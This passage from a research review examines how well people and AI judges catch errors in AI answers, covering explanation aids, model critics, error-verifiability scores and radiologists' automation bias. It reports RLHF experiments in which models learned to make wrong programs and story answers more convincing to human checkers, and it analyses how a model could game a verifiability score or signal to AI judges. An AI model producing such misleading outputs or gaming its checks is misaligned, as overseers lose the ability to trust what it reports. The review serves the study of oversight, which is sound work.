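Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones. Citations appear to have reversed this completely, but the interface also marked every wrong statement in red and highlighted the discrepancy in the analysis. It did neither for the right statements, so people could have told the two apart perfectly by colour alone.

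The result for code is more informative because participants saw no red marks. Their ratings still separated right statements from wrong ones far better than with no explanation, although more than half of that group described themselves as beginners at coding or had no experience. They may have just compared the figures in the statements with those in the output. Researchers would need to test the citations without the red marks to find out what the citations contribute, and test the red marks with a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. They would also need to record people's decisions, since Law and colleagues measured only how accurate people thought the statements were.

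### Prompts to think before accepting

Another approach is to interrupt users before they accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), these interruptions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on 214 people, who reviewed five pieces of writing by an AI, along with its plan for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the text. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

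Over-reliance was lowest with the assumption prompts and highest with the what-if prompts, a statistically significant difference. But neither differed significantly from having no prompt, so these comparisons don't establish that prompting people to think is better than not prompting them. People who received both prompts rated them the most helpful, although they didn't do reliably better than the other participants.

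A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, exactly reversed the ranking of the four groups. The assumption prompts now appeared to more than halve the odds of a correct assessment compared with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45), and the tasks with planted errors switched from lower accuracy to higher. Allowing for other factors can change a result, but this pattern suggests that the analysis may have counted wrong assessments as right and vice versa. If so, the assumption prompts did help. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the analysis can't be used as evidence for or against the prompts.

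The two prompts differed in how specific they were, as well as in the kind of thinking they encouraged. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a general template. The assumption prompts may have worked better because they contained hints about the particular task. There were also only three errors, each of a different type, so one unusual error could have had a large effect.

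### Critiques written by another model

Unlike an explanation, which usually gives reasons to accept an answer, a critique lists its possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

OpenAI later trained a model to critique code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Part of its training data came from people who inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

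But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead someone to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms. That is still valuable, but it means researchers have to compare the team with the critic alone as well as with the person alone. These results are for 2024 models, so the numbers may be very different today.

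Later work shows how much a checker's errors depend on its instructions. Park and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the flaws the researchers had planted in the moral reasoning. Like the human participants, the models had the most trouble detecting missing steps. The researchers then tried three sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the checker | Missing steps caught | Sound reasoning flagged | d′ |
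|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Instructions to look for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Listing the error types made the checker much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Telling it to look for missing steps caught even more of them, but only because it became much more likely to flag any reasoning, sound or not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pieces of reasoning lack a step and the rest are sound. With the list, the checker would raise 259 flags, of which 31% would be correct. With the instruction to look for missing steps, it would raise 540, of which 17% would be correct. It would catch 11 more errors but raise 270 more false alarms.

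A checker can make its flags easier to assess by showing the evidence for them. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a model's reasoning into sentences and works out how they depend on each other. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. Users can open a flagged step and read the evidence for and against it.

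To miss fewer errors, the tool flags claims for which it finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, so users will have to dismiss some false alarms. In interviews, 16 people said it helped them understand long reasoning and find faulty steps. It would also be useful to count how many correct steps they rejected because of a flag.

### Testing people on questions they can't answer alone

Aids matter most when users know too little to judge an answer themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to study this situation. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about the task than the participants do but less than experts. Participants try to get the right answers with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers only at the end, to score the results.

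The participants answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had too little time to read properly. They could discuss each question with an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone.

To score higher than the assistant, people must have rejected some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, even though they couldn't reliably answer the questions themselves. They could ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions. Final accuracy doesn't show how many errors they caught. Also, nobody had trained the assistant to defend wrong answers persuasively. The design is still useful in 2026, though testing current models would require harder questions.

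### When aids help, and why results conflict

The more successful aids gave users something to compare the answer with. The mathematics students could compare each step with the quantities in the problem, and the people who saw code could compare the chatbot's claims with the program's output. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4's reasoning only added arguments for a judgment that people could not check independently. Zhou and colleagues cite Fok and Weld for the view that explanations are useful only when they let people verify an answer step by step.

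Users also have to be able to make the comparison. Undergraduates can do school mathematics, so they mainly needed help finding the right place to look. The same graph might not help a patient reading an AI's argument about drug interactions. Missing steps are a problem even for capable users, because an aid that displays the AI's reasoning more clearly still shows only the steps the AI included.

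Planted errors may explain part of the conflict between studies. Zhou and colleagues planted an error in one step of each solution, so the evidence that it was wrong was always on the screen. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4 explained its own wrong labels, and a model's real mistakes are often consistent with the surrounding text. One possible remedy is to rewrite explanations so that errors are easier to verify.

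The studies also made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared one way of showing reasoning with another, while Chen and colleagues compared reasoning with a bare label. A graph may be better than plain text, and plain text may still be worse than no reasoning. A developer choosing an interface needs to compare the graph, the plain text and the bare label in the same test.

### What the aids cost in time

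In the tutoring experiment, people took about 6 or 7 seconds per example when they saw only GPT-4's label, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw its reasoning. Over 100 examples, showing the reasoning would add about eight minutes and lead to one or two more correct decisions, a difference that could easily be chance. Highlighting took at least as long, so neither kind of explanation was worth the time in this task.

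Although someone has to generate and check their graphs, the interactive mathematics solutions did not seem to take students longer to read. Students who used them were 5 to 7 seconds faster on average than those who read plain text, but the differences between groups were small enough that they could be due to chance.

For the thinking prompts, we only have ratings of how demanding people found the work. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between the four groups, although people found the assumption prompts less mentally demanding than both prompts together. These ratings don't show how long the prompts took, because an easy prompt can still take a minute. Law and colleagues report only an average of 23 or 24 minutes for a whole session, which doesn't show whether citations took longer to use than code.

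Whether an aid is worth the time it takes depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an aid adds 5 seconds to every answer and raises the detection rate from 40% to 60% without adding false alarms. If half of the answers are wrong, users catch 10 more errors in every 100 answers, which works out to 50 extra seconds per additional error caught. If 5% are wrong, they catch only one more error in every 100 answers, and catching it takes more than eight extra minutes. Showing the aid only when the model's confidence is low would save much of this time, but users would then get no help with the errors the model makes confidently.

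## Comparing models by how visible their errors are

Two equally accurate models can differ in how easily users catch their errors. Suppose each answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Users catch seven of the first model's ten errors but only two of the second's, and they raise equally few false alarms with both. Users therefore miss three errors from the first model and eight from the second.

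One model's errors may be easier to spot than another's because it contradicts itself or shows the step where it goes wrong, while the other leaves that step out and gives a consistent argument for the wrong answer. The first model may also sound less sure when it is wrong, or make its mistakes on subjects that users know well. These differences are in what the model writes and where it fails, so researchers can score the visibility of errors as a property of the model. They change only the model and keep the questions, instructions and readers the same. The score applies only to the kind of reader tested.

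### People checking answers from three model families

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published an early large comparison of this kind, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text, and others were trained further to follow instructions or please users. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule.

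The researchers first surveyed people about how hard the questions were and scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. They then classified about 4.2 million model responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal or text that doesn't answer the question). In a second survey, people judged whether model outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

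Larger models with more training gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones, because they had nearly stopped avoiding questions. This makes failures less visible even if people judge answers as well as before, because a refusal or irrelevant text is easy to recognize as a failure.

People often accepted the wrong answers. The researchers looked for a level of difficulty at which the model rarely erred and people caught the errors it did make. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are hard to solve but easy to check. People could recognise difficult questions, but this didn't make them reject enough of the answers.

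The second survey reports people's mistakes by difficulty, not by model. It therefore shows that people were poor at checking these models' answers in general, but it does not show that a wrong answer from GPT-4 was harder to catch than one from GPT-3. Most participants were also not experts in the subjects.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, which are now common. They later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call these examples anecdotal, and the models date from 2024. The exact failure rates are therefore out of date. The distinction between avoiding a question and answering it wrongly is still useful, because a test that scores only the answers a model gives will miss a change in how often it declines to answer.

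### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people rate wrong answers highly because they look right, RLHF could teach a model to make its errors less visible.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and the other wrote programs. For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 people judging story answers had three minutes per answer, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

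| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of programs that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong story answers accepted, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wrong story answers accepted, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The models barely became more accurate. When Wen and colleagues calculated how often people accepted wrong outputs, they counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

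The evaluators becoming more lenient in general doesn't explain it either. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4, so almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If they had become more lenient in general, they would have approved more correct programs too, and their error rate would have risen by less than their approval rate.

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated control flow. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests. On the story questions, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less after RLHF.

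In a published critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the story task, the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given no story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

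Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. This result removes the reason to expect that RLHF would mislead people on this task. But they didn't repeat the tests with people, so they didn't measure whether the remaining errors were easier or harder to catch.

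In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened inputs are common in training and that real judges often have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes some training, but a model that can't see the story can learn little except how to sound right. The story results are best read as showing what happens when nobody in the training process can check the answer.

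The programming result holds up better. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. The reward was also unusual, because a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests. The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is good evidence that training on a shallow check can hide errors from people who check in the same way, but it isn't an estimate of what RLHF does to a typical commercial model in 2026.

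### A score for error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard score for error verifiability, its term for how well an answer's explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. A reader first sees only the question and the answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. The same reader or a different one then judges the answer with its explanation.

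The first judgment sorts the answers into four groups. Wrong answers the reader accepts are hard to catch without help, and wrong answers the reader rejects are easy. Right answers divide the same way. The score is the share of correct judgments with the explanation, calculated for each group and then averaged.

| The answer is | Reader without the explanation | Correct judgments with the explanation |
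|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0.80 |
| Right | Rejects it | 0.70 |
| Right | Accepts it | 0.95 |

The score is (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4, or 0.71. In the first row, the explanation reveals two in five of the errors that readers missed when they saw only the answer. In the second, it leads readers to drop a correct suspicion one time in five.

Like balanced accuracy, the score gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, so a reader who accepts everything gets 0.5 (the average of 0, 0, 1 and 1). It also gives equal weight to easy and hard answers. In this example, the detection rate with the explanation would be 70% if readers without it accepted a quarter of the wrong answers and 50% if they accepted three quarters, but the score would be 0.71 in both cases.

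A reader who ignores the explanation and repeats the first judgment also gets 0.5 (0, 1, 0 and 1), however good that judgment was. This is sensible, because the explanation has added nothing. But a reader who instead works out each answer again and is right 80% of the time in every group will score 0.80, even if the explanation is useless.

The score should therefore be compared with a second score, from judgments made without the explanation and averaged over the same four groups. If the second score is also 0.80, the explanations haven't helped.

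### What training did to the score

Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as readers: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models could write out some reasoning before their verdict when they were not shown the explanation, but had to answer yes or no immediately when they were.

The researchers first followed two model families, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. Each started as a base model that only predicts text. It then learned from example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and from pairs of responses in which one was preferred (preference optimisation), before the final release. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The middle columns group the results by the verdict the judges gave without the explanation, and show the share of judgments that were correct with it.

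| Stage | Answers right | Wrong, accepted without | Wrong, rejected without | Right, rejected without | Right, accepted without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Preference optimisation | 82% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Released model | 88% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

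Zhu and colleagues tested both model families on four sets of questions. In all eight cases, the released model scored higher on error verifiability than the base model, by 0.05 to 0.13. Preference optimisation lowered the score only on GSM8K and raised it in the other six cases. These results don't fully support their conclusion that training greatly improves accuracy but leaves error verifiability flat or worse.

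The argument is stronger when wrong answers are considered separately. In all eight cases, the judges caught fewer of the wrong answers they had at first rejected without the explanation after preference optimisation than before it. In six of the eight, they also caught fewer of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. But in all eight they accepted more of the right answers they had at first rejected, so they had become more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

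The clearest case is OLMo 2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, because preference optimisation hardly changed its accuracy there (26% before and 27% after). With the optimised model's explanations, the judges caught 51% of the errors they had accepted without them, down from 58% before optimisation. They also recognised 39% of the right answers they had rejected, up from 29%. Averaging the groups gives a d′ of about 0.84 before and 0.87 after, so the judges' discrimination hardly changed. This suggests that preference optimisation changed their response bias by making the explanations more convincing for both right and wrong answers.

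### Stronger models

The researchers then compared seven released models on five sets of questions. These are the results for the two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

| Model | GSM8K: answers right | GSM8K: score | MATH500: answers right | MATH500: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.80 | 46.5% | 0.76 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 48.8% | 0.78 |
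| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 32.9% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.65 | 98.0% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 98.5% | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 90.3% | 0.83 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.63 | 78.7% | 0.77 |

On GSM8K, the four more accurate models all have lower scores than the other three. The difference comes almost entirely from wrong answers. Of the errors that the judges had accepted without the explanation, they caught only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's with the explanation, compared with 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

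Zhu and colleagues describe this as a consistent trend across all five sets, but MATH500 doesn't fit it well, because Llama 4 Maverick was right on 90% of those problems and still had the best score. Size doesn't explain the trend either, since Qwen3, which the paper groups with the frontier models, has only 8 billion parameters, about as many as the three models it calls small.

The lowest scores on MATH500 are also based on very few errors. The researchers drew 200 questions from each set, so an accuracy of 98% leaves the equivalent of four wrong answers. Those few errors determine half of the score, as much as the 196 correct answers do.

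The same model can also get different scores in different parts of the paper. The released version of Tulu scores 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 on GSM8K in three tables. The researchers may have drawn different questions or answers each time, but a range of 0.08 makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

### Harder questions or more persuasive explanations?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models become more persuasive as they become more capable, without their errors becoming easier to detect. A simpler possibility is that a strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on hard questions, where any reader would struggle to catch them.

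The score partly controls for this by grouping errors by whether a reader can catch them from the answer alone. But two groups are a crude measure of difficulty, because some questions in each group are harder than others. Suppose that in the harder group, explanations expose 60% of the errors on fairly hard questions and 20% of the errors on very hard ones, regardless of which model wrote the explanations. If 80% of a weak model's errors in this group are on fairly hard questions, explanations will expose 52% of its errors in the group. If only 20% of a strong model's errors in the group are on fairly hard questions, explanations will expose 28%. Suppose that the rate in the easier group also falls, from 86% to 74%, because the strong model's errors there are on harder questions too. The strong model's score will then be 0.09 lower, although its explanations are exactly as persuasive.

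Using judges weaker than the model makes this worse, because they may not be able to find the errors on questions that even the model got wrong. The low score then partly measures the gap in ability between the model and the judge.

Comparing models of equal accuracy should help show whose errors are more visible. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, Grok-4 and Qwen3 were each right about 71% of the time. With Grok-4's explanations, the judges caught 7% of the errors they had accepted when they saw only the answer, and 20% of those they had rejected. With Qwen3's explanations, the figures were 43% and 57%. Part of this difference is response bias, since the judges also accepted more of Grok-4's right answers. d′, again calculated from group averages, is about 0.5 for Grok-4 and 0.8 for Qwen3.

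There are reasons to doubt this apparent example of two equally accurate models whose errors differ in visibility. The two models may have failed on different questions. Their tie on MMLU is also odd, because Grok-4 was far ahead on the harder MMLU-Pro (69% against 51%), and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The program that marked these answers counted a response as wrong when it couldn't find an option letter. If it marked some right answers wrong for this reason, the judges were correct to accept them, but their decisions were scored as mistakes.

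Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, and they matter most for the best models. If the key marks four of a model's answers as wrong but two of them are correct, a perfect reader will appear to miss half of the errors.

Wen and colleagues used a better control by counting only questions that both models got wrong. A stricter version would use questions on which both models gave the *same* wrong answer, so that only the explanation differs. Multiple-choice questions make such pairs easy to find. Researchers would also have to check by hand that each answer is wrong. If readers still caught fewer of the stronger model's errors, question difficulty could not explain the difference.

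Until someone runs that comparison, the results for the seven models support the narrower claim that a small AI judge catches a smaller share of the errors made by very accurate models. This matters for anyone who has to check such a model, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to change how the model explains itself.

### Two ways of rewriting explanations

Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations but kept the final answers, in order to change error verifiability without changing accuracy. They used answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

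Changing only the style of the explanations had little effect on the score. The researchers rewrote them as numbered steps, in more formal language, or in simpler language. All three styles lowered the score on GSM8K for every model, by up to 0.08, and had small, mixed effects on MATH500.

Making doubtful answers sound unsure didn't help much either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's own confidence, measured in three ways, and reworded the least confident ones. Rewording every answer usually worked as well as rewording only the doubtful ones, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

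Two other methods raised the score. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the explanation to make the doubtful steps visible. For example, if the answer multiplies two quantities and most of the alternatives add them, the new explanation might include a warning that this step could be wrong.

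The other method, "oracle-rephrase", is for factual questions. A model lists the claims in an explanation, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then inserts a visible note next to any claim not labeled correct.

| Method | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase | MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
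| Reflect-and-rephrase | GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | MMLU | +0.036 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase | MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase | TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

Comparing alternatives helped with mathematics but not reliably with facts. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because calculations can reveal an inconsistency, whereas each claim in a factual explanation has to be checked separately.

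Reflect-and-rephrase made judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. For OLMo 2 on GSM8K, judgments improved in all four groups. For Llama 3.1 on MATH500, the share of errors judges caught rose by 11 percentage points in both wrong-answer groups. They accepted somewhat fewer right answers, but d′ still rose from about 1.5 to 1.7.

The method can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Such consistent mistakes may make up a larger share of the errors in very accurate models, and the researchers tested the method only on small models.

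Oracle-rephrase is a checking aid, so, as with OpenAI's code critic, researchers would need to compare the judgments of readers who see the notes against the stronger model's verdict alone. The name "oracle" is too strong, because the stronger model can be wrong. Someone with access to that model could also use its answer instead of the weaker model's.

### AI judges in place of readers

AI judges produced all the scores above. Using them makes it practical to compare many models, since no research group could pay people to judge so many answers. Any conclusion about human readers drawn from these scores depends on a small study with people.

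Zhu and colleagues chose 40 answers to MATH500 problems, ten for each of the four groups, which they formed using quick AI judgments. Nineteen university students each judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them. They had up to four minutes per answer and couldn't use calculators, notes or outside help. They had to pass a test of judging such answers to take part, so they were probably better at it than most students.

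The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the margin of error on this difference is around 9 percentage points, so the explanations may have had no effect or even a modest benefit. Since the 40 answers were spread evenly over the four groups, the explanations would also score roughly 0.81 with these students. The students would have scored about 0.84 without explanations, even though 0.81 would look respectable in the tables above.

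The researchers measured agreement between the students and the AI judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 in the settings chosen for the main experiments. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this means a student and an AI judge agreed about three times in four.

Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, their mistakes are unrelated, and half of the answers they judge are right, kappa will be about (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The last column of this table applies that formula.

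| What the AI judge did | AI judges' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Reported kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer, gave an immediate verdict | 0.550 | 0.836 | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Saw the answer, reasoned first | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| Saw the explanation too, gave an immediate verdict | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| Saw the explanation too, reasoned first | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.488 | 0.50 |

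The reported values are close to what we would expect if AI judges and students made unrelated mistakes. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Still, a kappa of 0.5 gives little evidence that AI judges fall for the same wrong answers as students, which is the most important requirement for using them in place of human readers. A more direct check would count how many of the errors that students often missed were also missed by the AI judges. It would also measure how often students agree with one another.

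Other work suggests that people and AI judges notice different things. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who judged model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), trained people found 65% of the major errors in translations, while three 2026 models found between 68% and 75%, although the comparison depends on how closely a marked passage has to match the error. An AI judge that finds more errors than people do would make a model's errors seem more visible than they are. In *M-GATE* (2026), however, models often missed subtle grammatical errors that native speakers catch. *M-GATE* deliberately used sentences that were hard for models, so this doesn't show how models do on ordinary text, but it does show that people can notice errors that an AI judge misses.

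Two of the negative results on rewriting may also depend on whether the reader is an AI model or a person. Numbered steps didn't help the AI judges, but students found more faulty steps when mathematics solutions had an interactive layout. An AI judge processes a whole page at once, so it may gain nothing from a layout that saves people effort. Cautious wording barely changed the judges' scores, but Steyvers and colleagues found that it lowered people's confidence in an answer. Nobody has shown that these changes would fail with human readers. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the two successful methods on people, and their human study covered only mathematics, so the scores for factual questions haven't been checked against human readers.

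It makes sense to screen many models or rewriting methods cheaply with AI judges, then test the few that matter with the people who will use them.

### Training models on the score

The next step would be to train models to make their errors visible. Zhou and colleagues propose adding the mistakes people make when checking a model's output to the loss that the model is trained to minimise. Zhu and colleagues call for training methods that directly improve error verifiability. Either approach would change what the measure means, because training would then reward anything that raises the model's score.

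A model can raise its score by adding errors that are easy to notice. Suppose ten of a model's wrong answers are in the first row of the invented example, and readers catch four of them. The model then replaces ten right answers with plausible wrong ones and gives each an absurd explanation, which readers always notice. Readers now catch 14 errors out of 20, so the first row rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the score from 0.71 to 0.79, although the model is less accurate and readers still miss six errors. Rewarding accuracy as well would discourage this, as would counting how many wrong answers readers accept per 100 questions instead of the share of errors they catch.

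A model could also learn to signal to the AI judges. If they react to a particular phrase, the model can use it whenever an answer is doubtful, and its score will rise even if people overlook the phrase. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that a good match with human judgment provides little protection, so a judge that agrees with people well enough to measure a model may not be good enough to train one. Their automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people, but people's error rate still rose by 14 points after training.

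Even accurate warnings can mislead readers. Readers who get used to notes beside doubtful claims may assume that someone has checked any claim without one. Errors that the training failed to expose would then be more convincing than before. A test with new readers wouldn't reveal this, because readers need time to form that assumption.

A model that can detect that an answer is probably wrong should usually correct it or decline to answer, rather than explain it badly. For example, the alternative answers used in reflect-and-rephrase could first help choose a better answer, and the warnings could then cover any remaining disagreement. If a model learns to decline more questions, researchers need to report how many, because the questions it still answers will be a different and probably easier set.

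Anyone who trains on such a score should therefore test the result with people who took no part in the training, and with AI judges from other developers. The comparison should use wrong answers that the model gave both before and after training, and report accuracy and all four groups separately. Where developers can check correctness directly, they may not need to train on readers' judgments. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

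## Error detection by clinicians, programmers and everyday users

The experiments described so far offer little evidence that people who know a subject well are better at catching an AI's mistakes in it. The trained tutors who judged examples of praise were no better than other people at telling GPT-4's right labels from its wrong ones. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were hardly any better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who didn't. Medicine offers a better test of whether expertise helps, because doctors train for years and researchers can compare doctors at different stages.

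### Experience in breast imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

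In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions instead of images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Twenty residents (doctors training to be radiologists) then read each case with an AI's estimate of cancer risk, and chose a biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up or routine screening. Half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

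The first three rows of the table show how often radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category, and the last two show how often residents chose the right next step.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
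| Written cases: residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases: residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The inexperienced radiologists showed almost no ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They departed from right suggestions 20% of the time and found the right category for 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, though they may have rejected a few more wrong suggestions and then chosen another wrong category. The very experienced radiologists did better, but they still miscategorized more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

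These figures compare cases with right suggestions to different cases with wrong ones, not the same cases before and after advice, so some of the gap could come from harder mammograms in the second set. The very experienced group also had only five radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. With each of them judging 12 wrong suggestions, the 45.5% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

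In the study with written cases, experience seemed to protect people almost completely from the AI's errors. Wrong estimates lowered early-stage residents' scores by 32 points and advanced residents' scores by about one. When a case was malignant and the AI underestimated the risk, early-stage residents chose the right next step only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

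The advanced residents resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. The residents had far less, so the difference probably comes from the task rather than experience. The residents worked from written cases that already described what the images showed, and the researchers had made sure that each description fitted the diagnosis. A resident who knew what the description implied could see that an estimate was far off. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, and a suggested category may have influenced what they saw. They had also just watched the AI get ten cases in a row right.

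Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also asked residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. These ratings measure error detection more directly than the residents' final decisions do. The advanced residents' median confidence fell from 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones. The early-stage residents' median fell only from 4 to 3, so they seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but not enough to reject them.

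Residents sometimes chose the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, but in 19% of those responses they still followed the estimate when choosing the next step. A test that recorded only the diagnosis would have missed these cases.

### Doctors trained to question AI

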